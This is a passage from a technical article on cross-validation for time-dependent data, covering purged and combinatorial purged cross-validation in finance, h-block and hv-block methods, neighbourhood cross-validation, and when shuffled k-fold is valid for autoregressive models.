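| Design | Reported correlation | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled 5-fold | 0.318 | 0.012 |
| Contiguous 5-fold | 0.004 | 0.012 |
| Purged 5-fold, 20 days deleted on each side | 0.000 | 0.012 |
| Walk-forward over the second half, 20-day gap | 0.017 | 0.015 |
| Test on the last 20%, 20-day gap | 0.044 | 0.028 |

Almost all of the improvement comes from keeping the blocks together. The drop from 0.004 to 0.000 is a third of a standard error, so the experiment doesn't show that purging adds anything here. It was unlikely to show a benefit because, with 600-day blocks, only about 5% of the test days have a label that overlaps a training label. Even a false correlation of 0.3 on those days would raise the overall score by about 0.015.

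Purging matters more when the blocks are short. With 50 folds of 60 days each, the same series would have 49 internal boundaries, with 19 exposed test days on each side of every boundary. In total, 1,862 of the 3,000 days, or 62%, would be exposed.

The walk-forward and last-20% scores are above zero by chance. Neither design leaks in this simulation, but they test on 1,500 and 600 days instead of 3,000, so their scores vary more from one simulated series to another.

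Li's moving averages reach back well over 20 days, so training inputs just after a test block contain many of the returns in the test labels. The purged score is still zero. At least for this model, shared returns in the inputs are harmless when the training label itself is independent of the test label. An embargo guards against dependence in the returns themselves. Li's simulated returns have no such dependence, but real returns do, so the experiment can't show whether an embargo justifies the training data it removes in a real market.

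### Testing every combination of blocks

Purged k-fold cross-validation produces one prediction for each day and so one simulated trading record, or backtest. Walk-forward validation, the usual method in finance, also produces only one backtest. López de Prado considers this a weakness, arguing that an analyst can easily tune a strategy to a single record, that the result depends on the particular order in which events occurred, and that the earliest decisions rest on very little data.

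His example of the second problem is a strategy for the S&P 500 index that starts in January 2007. Until March 2009 the data contain a mix of rallies and sell-offs, and the strategy learns to stay neutral. After that a long rally dominates the data, and by 2017 most of its forecasts are to buy. If the same years had run backwards, the strategy would have learned from a long rally before a crash, and its result would have been very different.

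Combinatorial purged cross-validation is his alternative. The analyst cuts the series into N contiguous blocks and tests on every possible choice of k of them, training on the other N − k after purging and embargo around each test block. The number of splits is the number of ways to choose k blocks from N. Each split tests k blocks, so across all splits each block serves as test data the following number of times:

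$$\varphi = \frac{k}{N}\binom{N}{k} = \binom{N-1}{k-1}.$$

With N = 6 and k = 2 there are 15 splits. Each block is in the test set of five of them, once with each of the other blocks. The analyst thus has five predictions for every day and can join them into five test histories that each cover the whole period. The table shows how López de Prado joins them. Each entry gives the two blocks left out of training for that prediction.

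| History | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Block 4 | Block 5 | Block 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 and 2 | 1 and 2 | 1 and 3 | 1 and 4 | 1 and 5 | 1 and 6 |
| B | 1 and 3 | 2 and 3 | 2 and 3 | 2 and 4 | 2 and 5 | 2 and 6 |
| C | 1 and 4 | 2 and 4 | 3 and 4 | 3 and 4 | 3 and 5 | 3 and 6 |
| D | 1 and 5 | 2 and 5 | 3 and 5 | 4 and 5 | 4 and 5 | 4 and 6 |
| E | 1 and 6 | 2 and 6 | 3 and 6 | 4 and 6 | 5 and 6 | 5 and 6 |

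History A therefore combines predictions from five models. The model trained without blocks 1 and 2 predicts both of them, and four other models predict one block each.

Before purging, each model has four of the six blocks, or two thirds of the data, to train on. Suppose the series has 1,200 days, with five-day labels and a 10-day embargo as before, and blocks 2 and 5 are the test set. The analyst deletes 4 days before each test block and 14 days after it, which removes 36 of the 800 candidate training days and leaves 764. The analyst has to do this for each test block separately, because code that treated blocks 2 through 5 as one test period would also delete blocks 3 and 4.

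The number of histories rises quickly with N and k, but so does the number of models to train, and a large k leaves little training data for each one.

| Blocks (N) | Test blocks (k) | Models to train | Test histories | Training share before purging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | 6 | 1 | 83% |
| 6 | 2 | 15 | 5 | 67% |
| 10 | 2 | 45 | 9 | 80% |
| 10 | 8 | 45 | 36 | 20% |
| 16 | 8 | 12,870 | 6,435 | 50% |

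With k = 1, the method is ordinary purged k-fold. The row with 10 blocks and 8 test blocks uses skfolio's defaults. *Hopfield Networks for Asset Allocation* (2024), which tested neural networks that choose portfolios, used these values with 21 days each for purging and embargo. Each split left two of the ten blocks for training, and the study set aside a fifth of that data to decide when to stop training, so the networks fitted their weights to at most 16% of the data. A model that needs several years of prices to learn anything may look useless in such a test. The 36 histories can't correct this, because they all come from models trained on this little data.

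### What the spread of the histories measures

López de Prado's main argument for the method is that it gives a distribution of Sharpe ratios instead of a single, probably overfitted estimate. The Sharpe ratio is a strategy's average return, usually in excess of a safe investment's, divided by the standard deviation of its returns. A distribution would be valuable because investors care about how badly a strategy might do as well as its average.

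But the histories all use the same market. In the table above, every history trades block 3 at the same prices, and only the model differs. The models are also similar, because any two that predict the same block share three of their four training blocks.

Some simple algebra shows what this does to the spread. Let S_p be the score of history p, and write it as

$$S_p = \theta + m + u_p .$$

Here θ is the strategy's long-run skill, m is the luck of the years in the record, and u_p is the effect of which blocks trained the models in history p. Because m is the same in every history, it cancels when the analyst compares their scores. The spread of the scores therefore reflects only the variation in u_p, and it understates even that, because shared training data make the u_p similar.

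An extreme case is a strategy that always buys, whatever the training data. Its five histories are identical, so its distribution of Sharpe ratios is a single point, and it would still be a single point with 6,435 histories. The distribution therefore doesn't show how uncertain the true ratio is. The standard error of the annual ratio is about 0.3 after ten years of daily returns, by the formula López de Prado uses in the same paper, if the true ratio is small and the returns are roughly normal.

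The way the analyst joins the predictions into histories is also arbitrary. Each block has five predictions, and any of them can go into any history. With six blocks, there are 120⁵ ways to form five histories, almost 25 billion. The average return over all five is the same each time, but the highest and lowest Sharpe ratios depend on the arrangement, so the worst of the five histories would be hard to defend as an estimate of a bad outcome.

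*Avoiding Backtesting Overfitting by Covariance-Penalties* (2019) raises a related objection to combinatorially symmetric cross-validation, a similar method that López de Prado developed with others. This method chooses the best strategy on half of the blocks, checks it on the other half, and repeats this for every way of dividing the blocks in half. The objection is that its inventors did not look closely enough at how strongly the test sets correlate. Two different halves share nearly half their blocks on average, whereas the test sets in k-fold cross-validation share none.

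The spread is still useful for the narrower purpose of checking whether a strategy's success depends on the years used to train it. If a strategy earns a high return in history A but loses money in history D, its success does depend on those years, and an investor should distrust it. A single backtest would not show this. Averaging over the histories also makes the overall score less sensitive to the choice of training blocks. Every block gets tested, including the first, which walk-forward validation cannot test.

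### Simulated markets and the comparison with walk-forward validation

In *Backtest overfitting in the machine learning era* (*Knowledge-Based Systems*), Arian, Norouzi Mobarekeh and Seco (2024) compared k-fold, purged k-fold, walk-forward and combinatorial purged cross-validation. They tested them on artificial prices generated from models with changing volatility, sudden jumps and switches between market regimes. One of their measures was the probability of backtest overfitting, which is the chance that the strategy that performs best on the data used to choose it does worse than the median strategy on other data.

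The combinatorial method did best on this measure and walk-forward validation did worst, while k-fold and purged k-fold performed about equally. The similarity between those two is consistent with Li's result that purging made no detectable difference with long blocks. *Interpretable Hypothesis-Driven Trading* (2025) uses walk-forward validation to test trading signals. It accepts that the combinatorial method is better at limiting overfitting, but calls walk-forward the industry standard for realistic trading simulation.

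These two judgements are compatible. The probability of overfitting measures how well a design picks the better of several strategies. Walk-forward validation is at a disadvantage on this measure because it tests on fewer days and trains its early models on little data. The measure doesn't show how closely the reported return matches what an investor would have earned, and simulated markets may overstate how well the combinatorial method does on that. If regimes recur with fixed probabilities, later data are as good as earlier data for learning about them. Real markets also change in ways that don't recur, such as when a new kind of trader arrives or a profitable pattern becomes widely known.

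With six blocks and two test blocks, the combinatorial method makes 30 block-length tests. Only six use a model trained entirely on earlier data. These are the five tests of block 6 and the one test of block 5 in which block 6 is also held out. In the other 24, the training data includes at least one later block. In the S&P 500 example, a model tested on the crash of 2008 would usually have trained on the recovery that followed. An embargo would remove only the first few days of that recovery from the training data.

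López de Prado replies that if training on later data made backtests too optimistic, strategies tested backwards, from the latest data to the earliest, should systematically beat those tested forwards. He writes that they do not, though he gives no figures. Even if he is right, the comparison misses the main difficulty, because a backward test still has to predict a period beyond the edge of its training data, just as a forward test does. Most tests in the combinatorial method have training data on both sides, so the model only has to fill in a gap between periods it was trained on. When a market drifts gradually, this is easier than predicting beyond the edge in either direction.

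His complaint that walk-forward results depend on the order of events has a similar limit. It applies when someone wants to know whether a forecasting method works in general, since events could have happened in many other orders. But an investor who asks what the strategy would have earned since 2007 has to use the actual order, in which the crash came before the rally.

Walk-forward validation also does not protect an analyst who tries many strategies and reports the best. *Spurious Predictability in Financial Machine Learning* (Nikolopoulos, 2026) shows that such a search produces statistically significant backtests even when nothing is predictable.

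Where the series is plausibly stationary, Li recommends using purged k-fold or the combinatorial method to choose between models and settings, since both train on much of the data and test on all of it. The chosen model is then checked on a final stretch of later data that played no part in any choice. This check is closest to real trading but also the least precise. In Li's experiment, the standard error of the test on the last 20% was more than twice that of purged 5-fold. For a quoted estimate of live performance, Li recommends walk-forward validation that repeats the whole tuning procedure at each step, as the investor would have had to do.

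## Regression with correlated errors: deleting the neighbours of each test point

Return labels overlap for a known number of days, but in many regressions the dependence comes from noise, and the analyst does not know how far it reaches. Suppose daily soil moisture follows a slow seasonal curve f, and each reading differs from the curve by an error e:

$$y_t = f(t) + e_t .$$

One heavy rainfall pushes several readings in a row above the curve, so the errors of neighbouring days are positively correlated. The analyst estimates f by averaging nearby readings and must choose the width of the averaging window. The classic method is leave-one-out cross-validation, which tests the model on each observation after training it on all the others. When errors are positively correlated, this method tends to produce a window that is far too narrow.

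### Why the score favours a curve that follows the noise

Let f̂ be the height of the fitted curve at time t when the analyst leaves out observation t, and let σ² be the variance of the errors. The errors average zero, so the expected leave-one-out score is

$$E\big[(y_t-\hat f\,)^2\big] = \sigma^2 + E\big[(\hat f-f)^2\big] - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(\hat f, e_t).$$

The second term on the right measures how far the fitted curve is from the true one, which is what the analyst wants to minimise. The first term is the same for every curve. The covariance is zero if the errors are independent, because f̂ then contains nothing related to e_t. Carmack, Spence and Schucany (2011), in *Generalized Correlated Cross-Validation (GCCV)*, point out that leaving out one observation no longer removes this term when errors are correlated. A curve that stays close to the neighbouring readings picks up part of e_t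 from them, and its score improves. (The covariance also vanishes for some models that forecast each value from earlier ones, and Burman and Nolan (1992), in *Data-Dependent Estimation of Prediction Functions*, argue that ordinary cross-validation works unaltered there.)

Wood (2024), in *On Neighbourhood Cross Validation*, gives a small example. The true curve is a constant, and each error is the sum of three consecutive random draws:

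$$e_t = \varepsilon_{t-1}+\varepsilon_t+\varepsilon_{t+1}.$$

Neighbouring errors share two of their three draws, so their correlation is 2/3. The correlation is 1/3 for errors two steps apart and zero for errors three or more steps apart. The analyst estimates the constant by averaging all readings up to k steps away on each side. Because the curve is flat, the widest window is best.

With k = 1, leave-one-out predicts each reading as the average of its two neighbours. In multiples of σ², that average has a variance of 2/3 and a covariance of 2/3 with the test point's error, so the expected score is 1 + 2/3 − 4/3 = 1/3. The same calculation for wider windows gives the second column below. The third column shows the score if the analyst also deletes the two nearest readings on each side, and the last column shows the finished curve's error on a new reading with an independent error.

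| Window half-width k | Leave-one-out score | Score with two neighbours deleted on each side | Error on an independent reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | – | 1.70 |
| 2 | 0.46 | – | 1.49 |
| 3 | 0.70 | 1.50 | 1.37 |
| 5 | 0.85 | 1.35 | 1.25 |
| 10 | 0.94 | 1.17 | 1.14 |
| 20 | 0.97 | 1.08 | 1.07 |

Leave-one-out ranks the windows in the reverse of the correct order. Its scores are also below 1, which is impossible for predictions of independent readings, since even the true curve has an expected squared error of σ². Deleting two neighbours on each side of the test point removes all the covariance and restores the correct order. The scores in that column are slightly too high because each prediction averages five fewer readings than the finished curve does.

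### Weak correlation is enough

Hart (1991), in *Kernel Regression Estimation with Time Series Errors*, proved that this happens more generally with running averages that give nearer readings more weight. If the errors are sufficiently correlated, the probability that leave-one-out chooses a window close to the narrowest available tends to 1 as the series grows. With such a window, the fitted curve runs through nearly every data point. If each error is ρ times the previous one plus fresh noise, a ρ above 0.164 is sufficient with a standard choice of weights.

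Positive correlation calls for a wider window, because averaging neighbouring readings then cancels less of the noise. In Hart's simulations, the gap between the chosen and the best window widths grows as the correlation increases. The simulations choose the window with a formula by Rice that, like leave-one-out, is designed for uncorrelated errors. The table gives average half-widths, converted to time steps, over 100 simulated series at the lower of two noise levels.

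| Correlation of neighbouring errors | Best, 100 points | Chosen, 100 points | Best, 300 points | Chosen, 300 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.9 | 7.3 | 18.0 | 16.7 |
| 0.35 | 8.4 | 4.2 | 20.0 | 4.8 |
| 0.70 | 9.4 | 3.6 | 23.8 | 3.1 |

More data makes the problem worse. At a correlation of 0.35, the chosen window is half as wide as it should be with 100 points and a quarter as wide with 300.

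Hart also smoothed an index of European wheat prices from 1500 to 1869. Rice's formula chose a half-width of 2.1 years, while two versions that allowed for correlation chose 37 and 24 years. The 2.1-year half-width gives a rough curve that fails to describe the slow movement in prices, but Hart notes that it would be good for filling in missing years, where the neighbours' errors are available and help.

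One way to repair the score is to estimate the covariance and correct for it, as Hart did for the wheat prices. Carmack and colleagues build the correlations into a formula that needs only one fit, and *Cross-Validation for Correlated Data* (2019) corrects the cross-validation score for the bias. These methods keep all the training data but need a good estimate of the correlations, which is hard to get before the curve is known. In simulations by Carmack and colleagues, their preferred formula smoothed too much in short series with little noise when the correlations were overestimated. The other way is to delete the neighbours of each test point until the covariance is close to zero.

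### From leaving out neighbours to h-block cross-validation

Several statisticians arrived at the idea of deleting each test point's neighbours in the late 1980s and early 1990s. Chu and Marron (1991), in *Comparison of Two Bandwidth Selectors with Dependent Errors*, studied "leave-(2l + 1)-out" cross-validation, which removes the test point and l neighbours on each side. They compared it with partitioned cross-validation, which splits the series into several series of more widely spaced points, and worked out how the chosen window width varies from sample to sample with each method.

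Burman, Chow and Nolan gave the idea its lasting name in *A cross-validatory method for dependent data* (1994). Their h-block cross-validation tests on one observation, deletes the h observations on each side, and trains on the remaining

$$n - 2h - 1$$

observations, or a few more near the ends of the series. It then repeats this for every observation.

Burman, Chow and Nolan made h a fixed fraction of n, between 0 and 1/2. Zheng (2019), in *hv-Block Cross Validation is not a BIBD*, recounts that Chu's thesis and a 1989 book by Györfi and colleagues had required h to be a share of n that shrinks to zero as n grows. With a fixed fraction of one tenth, 200 observations leave 159 for training and 2,000 leave 1,599. The gap therefore outgrows any finite range of dependence as the series lengthens, but each fit always omits about a fifth of the data.

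To offset the pessimism that comes from training on less data, Burman, Chow and Nolan added a correction. *A survey of cross-validation procedures for model selection* describes h-block as modified cross-validation plus a corrective term. A correction that Burman had published in 1989 for k-fold cross-validation shows how such a term works. Applied to h-block, it gives

$$\mathrm{CV}_h^{*} = \mathrm{CV}_h + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j}\big(y_j-\hat f(x_j)\big)^2 - \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i}\sum_{j}\big(y_j-\hat f_{-i}(x_j)\big)^2 .$$

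Here x_j stands for the inputs of observation j, f̂ is the model fitted to all the data, and f̂₋ᵢ is the model fitted without observation i and its h neighbours on each side. Both added terms measure the fit to the whole series. f̂ fits the series better than the f̂₋ᵢ models, and the difference estimates how much the deletions reduce accuracy.

Linear regression with independent errors shows how much deleting neighbours raises the score. A model with d coefficients fitted to m observations has an expected squared error of about σ²(1 + d/m) on new data. With n = 100 and d = 10, this is 1.10σ² for the model fitted to all the data. Deleting the test point and h = 20 neighbours on each side leaves 59 observations for training, and the uncorrected score is about 1.17σ². With h = 5 the score is 1.11σ², so little correction is needed. With n = 1,000 and h = 200, the uncorrected score is 1.017σ²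 and the full-data value is 1.010σ².

In Burman, Chow and Nolan's simulations, their modified method did better than ordinary cross-validation. *A survey of cross-validation procedures for model selection* reports that in simulations with several kinds of short-range dependence, the correction mattered when h/n was not small, particularly in short series.

### Finding the true model as the data grow

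A method can estimate prediction error well and still fail to select the true model, as Shao showed for leave-one-out in *Linear model selection by cross-validation* (1993). Suppose an analyst compares linear regressions with different sets of predictors, and one regression contains exactly the predictors that matter. A selection method is consistent if its probability of choosing that regression tends to 1 as n grows. Leave-one-out is not consistent, even with independent errors, because its probability of choosing a model with superfluous predictors does not tend to 0.

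The case of one useless predictor shows why. Adding it reduces the sum of squared residuals by σ²Z², where Z is a standard normal random number, because any extra predictor fits some of the noise. In large samples, leave-one-out in effect adds a penalty of 2σ² for the extra coefficient, so it selects the larger model whenever Z² exceeds 2, which happens about 16% of the time. That probability does not depend on n, so collecting more data does not reduce it.

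Shao's remedy was to make the test sets much larger than the training sets. If the analyst trains on m observations, tests on the other n − m and averages over a balanced set of splits, the penalty becomes about (1 + n/m)σ². Training on half the data reduces the chance of a wrong choice to about 8%, and training on a tenth reduces it to about 0.1%. For consistency, m must grow without limit while m/n goes to zero.

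Using small training sets goes against the usual advice to train on as much data as possible, because the aim is different. Small training sets exaggerate the error that each extra coefficient adds, which helps to expose useless predictors. But they also make the score a poor estimate of the final model's error and make it easier to miss a real predictor with a weak effect. Choosing the width of a smoothing window doesn't require small training sets. Hart notes that with independent errors, leave-one-out's choice approaches the best window as n grows.

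### hv-block cross-validation

Racine (2000), in *Consistent cross-validatory model-selection for dependent data*, showed that h-block cross-validation has the same defect as leave-one-out and tends to choose models that are too large. Racine's modification replaces the single test point with a block of 2v + 1 points, keeping the gap of h on each side. The training set then has

$$n_c = n - 2v - 2h - 1$$

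observations when the block is far enough from the ends. If L_i is the average error on the block centred on observation i, the score is

$$\mathrm{CV}_{hv} = \frac{1}{n-2v}\sum_{i=v+1}^{n-v} L_i .$$

The test block moves one step at a time, so successive test sets overlap, unlike those of purged k-fold. Setting v = 0 gives h-block cross-validation, and also setting h = 0 gives leave-one-out.

Following Shao, Racine required the ratio of test points to training points, (2v + 1)/n_c, to grow without limit. Zheng adds that any constant v leaves the method inconsistent.

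Under this rule, the models train only on data near the two ends of the series. With n = 1,000, h = 20 and v = 450, each test block has 901 points and can occupy 100 positions, from observations 1–901 to observations 100–1,000. A block in the middle leaves 59 training points, and a block at either end leaves 79. All the training points therefore come from the first 79 and last 79 observations, and no model trains on the 842 in between. This does no harm if the series is stationary, but it would be a strange way to study a series that drifts.

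Zheng reports that in Racine's simulations, hv-block chose the right model more reliably than h-block or ordinary cross-validation when n was large. The advantage in short series is less certain. Cooper, Simpson and colleagues object in *Cross-validatory model selection for Bayesian autoregressions with exogenous regressors* (2023) that large-sample results do not account for how much the scores vary in samples of realistic size.

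### The missing proof

Racine also claimed that hv-block is consistent for stationary data in general. The claim rested on Shao's proof, which requires the test sets to form a balanced incomplete block design. In such a design, all test sets have the same size, and every pair of observations appears together in the same number of test sets. It follows that every single observation also appears equally often. Zheng gives this example with seven observations and test sets of three:

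```
123  145  167  246  257  347  356
```

Each observation appears in three sets, and each pair of observations in exactly one. For example, observations 2 and 5 appear together only in {2, 5, 7}. Because of this balance, averaging over the splits treats all the data alike.

Zheng showed that hv-block does not have this property. With n = 10 and v = 2, the test sets are 1–5, 2–6 and so on up to 6–10. The ten observations appear in the following numbers of test sets:

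```
observation   1  2  3  4  5  6  7  8  9 10
test sets     1  2  3  4  5  5  4  3  2  1
```

Observations 5 and 6 appear together in four test sets, 1 and 2 in one, and 1 and 6 in none. No other arrangement of ten observations into six test sets of five could make every pair appear together equally often, because each pair would have to appear together 4/3 times, which is impossible.

Zheng checked 64 later papers that cited Racine and found that ten repeated the error and none of the others pointed it out. Racine encouraged Zheng to write the note.

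Zheng's result leaves open whether hv-block is consistent, because Shao's proof relies on balance but another proof might not need it. Restoring balance to the design would not be enough to prove consistency, because Shao's theorem assumes independent errors and a proof for hv-block has to handle dependent ones. No such proof appears to have been published since, so the evidence that hv-block is consistent still comes from simulations.

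### Making deletion fast enough for routine use

h-block cross-validation can also require a lot of computation. Scoring a single setting on a series of 1,000 observations takes 1,000 model fits, and an analyst may want to tune several settings at once. Wood eliminated most of this computation for a large class of smooth regression models. Fitting such a model means minimising its error on the data plus penalties on how much its curves bend. The analyst has to choose the weight of each penalty, as the user of a running average chooses the window.

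Neighbourhood cross-validation is Wood's name for a general family of designs in which the analyst specifies, for every round, which points to delete and which to predict. Predicting one point and deleting it with h neighbours on each side gives h-block. Instead of refitting the model in every round, Wood starts from the coefficients β̂ fitted to all the data and takes one step towards the fit without the deleted points:

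$$\hat\beta_{-i} \approx \hat\beta + H_{-i}^{-1}\, g_i .$$

The vector g_i is the gradient of the deleted points' error with respect to the coefficients, so it measures how strongly those points affected the fit. The matrix H₋ᵢ contains the second derivatives of the remaining points' error plus the penalty. For squared error the step is exact, and for other measures the approximation error shrinks quickly as n grows. H₋ᵢ differs only slightly from the full-data matrix, so the computer can update a stored factorisation instead of computing a new one. The number of operations for all n rounds then grows with problem size at the same rate as for a single fit, although the method is still slower in practice than the usual alternatives.

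Wood tested the method on a simulated wavy curve with a correlation of 0.6 between successive errors, deleting four neighbours on each side of each test point. The table shows the results over 500 simulated series of each length. Coverage is the share of the curve that lies inside the nominal 95% confidence intervals.

| Method | Coverage, n = 250 | Squared error, n = 250 | Coverage, n = 1,000 | Squared error, n = 1,000 |
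|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbourhood cross-validation | 92% | 0.085 | 94% | 0.024 |
| Model of the correlated errors | 74% | 0.297 | 97% | 0.022 |
| Likelihood method assuming independence | 64% | 0.159 | 70% | 0.046 |
| Fast approximation to leave-one-out | 61% | 0.241 | 67% | 0.072 |

The second row uses the correct model for these errors. It was slightly more accurate than deletion with 1,000 points but did much worse with 250, presumably because it sometimes fitted the waves of the curve as correlated noise. Deleting four neighbours leaves a correlation of about 0.08 between the test point and the nearest training point, which evidently did little harm.

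Wood applied neighbourhood cross-validation to a model that predicts the load on the UK electricity grid between 6:00 and 6:30 each morning from the load 24 hours earlier, the day of the week, the time of year, the temperature and a slow trend. Wood first fitted the model to data from 2011 to 2015 with a standard method that assumes independent errors, and found that the errors were correlated up to nine days apart. Neighbourhood cross-validation with nine days deleted on each side of each test point produced a smoother trend and seasonal curve.

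Both versions had an average error of 1.1% on the data used to fit them. On the first half of 2016, the error rose to 3.0% for the standard version and 1.6% for the version that deleted neighbours. The standard version's 95% prediction intervals contained 65% of the actual loads, compared with 91% for the other version. Wood concedes that an expert could have imposed a smoother trend by hand and predicted about as well. But a full day's forecast takes 48 models, and operators have to refit them regularly, so they have little time to adjust each one. Choosing the penalties by predicting each week of the final year from earlier data alone gave almost the same accuracy.

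Deletion works only if the curve changes much more slowly than the noise. In *Neighbourhood cross-validation for time series*, Miller (2024) fitted a curve to a year of daily soil moisture from a site near Dundee. A standard fit used the equivalent of 14.9 free parameters and followed many short wet and dry spells. Deleting 20 days on each side of each test day reduced that to 3.2 and left a broad seasonal curve. We cannot tell from the readings whether a dry spell in April belongs to the season or to the noise. Miller wanted the pattern of the whole year and chose the width of the deleted stretch accordingly.

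## Forecasting from lagged values: when ordinary cross-validation works

In the soil moisture example, the noise on one day resembled the noise on the next, and the model could use that resemblance only by fitting its curve to the noise. A forecaster can instead give the model recent values of the series as inputs. If those inputs account for all the dependence between successive values, the remaining errors are uncorrelated, and the main objection to a shuffled split no longer applies.

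Burman and Nolan argued along these lines in 1992. In *A note on the validity of cross-validation for evaluating autoregressive time series*, Bergmeir, Hyndman and Koo (2018) showed that k-fold cross-validation is valid for a purely autoregressive model if the series is stationary and the model's errors are uncorrelated. A purely autoregressive model predicts a series only from its own past values.

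### A target that reappears as an input

To fit such a model with ordinary regression software, the analyst turns the series into a table in which each row holds a target and the values just before it, called its lags. *New Approaches in Time Series Forecasting* (Bergmeir, 2013) lays out a short series this way with four lags. The table below uses eight values from that series (14, 10, 26, 11, −13, −15, −8, 35) and two lags, with one row held out.

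| Time t | Value at t − 2 | Value at t − 1 | Target | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 14 | 10 | 26 | training |
| 4 | 10 | 26 | 11 | training |
| 5 | 26 | 11 | −13 | test |
| 6 | 11 | −13 | −15 | training |
| 7 | −13 | −15 | −8 | training |
| 8 | −15 | −8 | 35 | training |

The test target, −13, also appears as an input in two training rows. A regression learns from how targets relate to inputs, so this overlap does harm only if the training rows carry information about the part of −13 that the model can't predict. Many forecasters reject shuffled splits outright because the overlap looks like leakage.

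The simplest autoregressive model shows when they do. Suppose that

$$y_t = a\,y_{t-1} + e_t ,$$

and that the analyst leaves out row t and estimates a from the other rows by least squares. The estimate is

$$\hat a_{-t} = a + \frac{\sum_{j\ne t} y_{j-1}e_j}{\sum_{j\ne t} y_{j-1}^2},$$

and the prediction for the test row is this number times y_{t−1}. As with the smoothed curves, the score misleads to the extent that the prediction covaries with the test row's error e_t. Treat the denominator as a fixed number for the moment. The covariance is then a sum of terms proportional to

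$$E\big[\,y_{t-1}\,e_t\,y_{j-1}\,e_j\,\big].$$

If row j comes before row t, then e_t is the newest quantity in the product. A new error averages zero whatever happened before it, so the term is zero. If row j comes after row t, the same is true of e_j. Every term vanishes, and the shuffled score is sound. (The argument needs each error to average zero given the whole past, which is slightly stronger than zero correlation.)

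In the table, −13 includes row 5's error and affects how much weight the fit gives to row 6. But row 6 can move the coefficient up or down only through its own error, which is unrelated to row 5's error.

However, the denominator is not fixed, because it contains y_t and later values, which all depend on e_t. Lusompa (2025), in *A Note on the Finite Sample Bias in Time Series Cross-Validation*, points out that the covariance is therefore generally not zero in a finite sample, even when the model is exactly right. According to Lusompa, both earlier proofs assume this covariance is zero and concern a different part of the score, the variance of the predictions.

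The bias disappears as the series grows, because the estimated coefficients converge to constants. Lusompa's note shows that some bias can remain in a short series, but it gives no figure for the size and so does not show that the bias matters in practice. For the last row of the series, the covariance is exactly zero because the model depends only on earlier data. The same is true of one-step forecasts in every round of walk-forward validation.

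### What a missing lag does

Imagine two machines that take turns filling sacks of flour. Each sack's weight resembles that of the previous sack from the same machine, and the machines don't affect each other. If y_t is the deviation of sack t from the average weight, then

$$y_t = a\,y_{t-2} + e_t .$$

Each sack and the one directly before it come from different machines, so an analyst who predicts a sack only from the previous one is using a useless input. The right coefficient is zero. The model's error is then y_t itself, and errors two steps apart have correlation a.

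Cross-validation can still favour this model. The fitted coefficient depends on products of successive weights. If sacks 10 and 11 are both heavy, both machines are probably running heavy, and sacks 12 and 13 are likely to be heavy too. Training rows near the test row therefore shift the coefficient in the direction that improves the prediction for the test row.

The table shows the effect for leave-one-out cross-validation with n rows, to first order in 1/n. Each entry is the expected squared error minus the error from always predicting the average weight, in multiples of the variance of y.

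| Correlation a | Leave-one-out score | Error on an independent stretch |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +1/n | +1/n |
| 0.5 | −1/n | +3/n |
| 0.8 | −7/n | +9/n |

With 200 sacks and a = 0.8, the one-lag model appears 3.5% better than predicting the average but is actually 4.5% worse. Leave-one-out gives the useless model the better score, on average, whenever a exceeds 1/3. Adding the weight two sacks back as a second input leaves only e_t as the error and fixes the problem.

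Including too many lags is less harmful than including too few. Bergmeir and colleagues note that errors are uncorrelated when a model contains a more appropriate one as a special case, which is common in machine learning. For example, eight of the coefficients in a ten-lag model can be estimated near zero, and cross-validation can then detect overfitting as usual.

### Checking the residuals

This gives the analyst a practical test. After cross-validation, the analyst puts the held-out errors back in time order and looks for autocorrelation. The usual tool is the Ljung–Box test, which combines the first m autocorrelations r_1, …, r_m of the errors into

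$$Q = n(n+2)\sum_{d=1}^{m}\frac{r_d^2}{n-d}$$

and asks whether Q is larger than chance would produce. If it is, the model is missing some of the dependence, the cross-validation score may be too low, and the analyst should add lags or use a different split. The number m has to be large enough to reach the likely omissions. Hourly data with a weekly cycle need at least 168 lags in the check.

The test's result depends heavily on the length of the series. With uncorrelated errors, an estimated autocorrelation has a standard error of about 1/√n, which is 0.1 for 100 observations and 0.01 for 10,000. The test will often miss a real autocorrelation of 0.15 in the short series, and a model with a harmless 0.03 will usually fail in the long one. Hyndman's blog post *Thoughts on the Ljung-Box test* explains that real models should be expected to fail with enough data, because none is perfect. The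 size of the autocorrelations is therefore more informative than the p-value. For the flour sacks with a = 0.8, the autocorrelation at two steps would stand out even in a short record.

Choosing lags is also part of training, so it should be repeated inside each fold, even when the errors are uncorrelated. Gogas (2026), in *4Cast Lab*, a description of a free forecasting application, tested this with 80 rows and 120 inputs of pure noise. Selecting inputs once on all the training rows gave a cross-validated AUC of 0.77. (AUC is the chance that a classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5.) Repeating the selection inside each fold gave 0.42.

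### Comparisons on stationary series

Several teams have checked the theory with the same basic experiment. They hide the last part of each series and use several methods to estimate a model's error from the earlier part. Then they train the model on the whole earlier part, measure its error on the hidden part, and see which estimate was closest to that error.

Bergmeir and Benítez (2012), in *On the use of cross-validation for time series predictor evaluation*, tested cross-validation on stationary series, some simulated and some real. According to *A Comparative Study of Performance Estimation Methods for Time Series Forecasting* (Cerqueira, Torgo and colleagues, 2017), cross-validation estimated the later error more closely than a test on the last block did. Shuffling caused no practical problem, though Bergmeir and Benítez recommended contiguous blocks. The simulations behind the 2018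 result used 1,000 series of 200 values from each of three stationary processes. Cross-validation was again closer, provided that the model had the right form.

Cerqueira and colleagues objected that a single test on the last block is a weak baseline, and that using series of only 200 values favours any method that uses all the data. They compared ten methods on simulated data from three stationary processes, with 200 series of 700 values from each. For two of the processes, 10-fold cross-validation with contiguous folds and a gap ranked first. Cross-validation without a gap also ranked near the top, with either contiguous or shuffled folds.

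A fourth kind of cross-validation did badly there. It shuffles the rows and then deletes every training row within a few steps of any test row. Shuffling scatters the test rows throughout the series, so these deletions remove most of the data. With 10 folds and five rows deleted on each side, a row stays in the training set only if neither it nor any of its ten neighbours is a test row. The probability of this is 0.9¹¹, or 31%. A neural network trained on so little data makes larger errors, so the method overestimated the later error. Deleting neighbours leaves enough training data only when the test rows are grouped in blocks.

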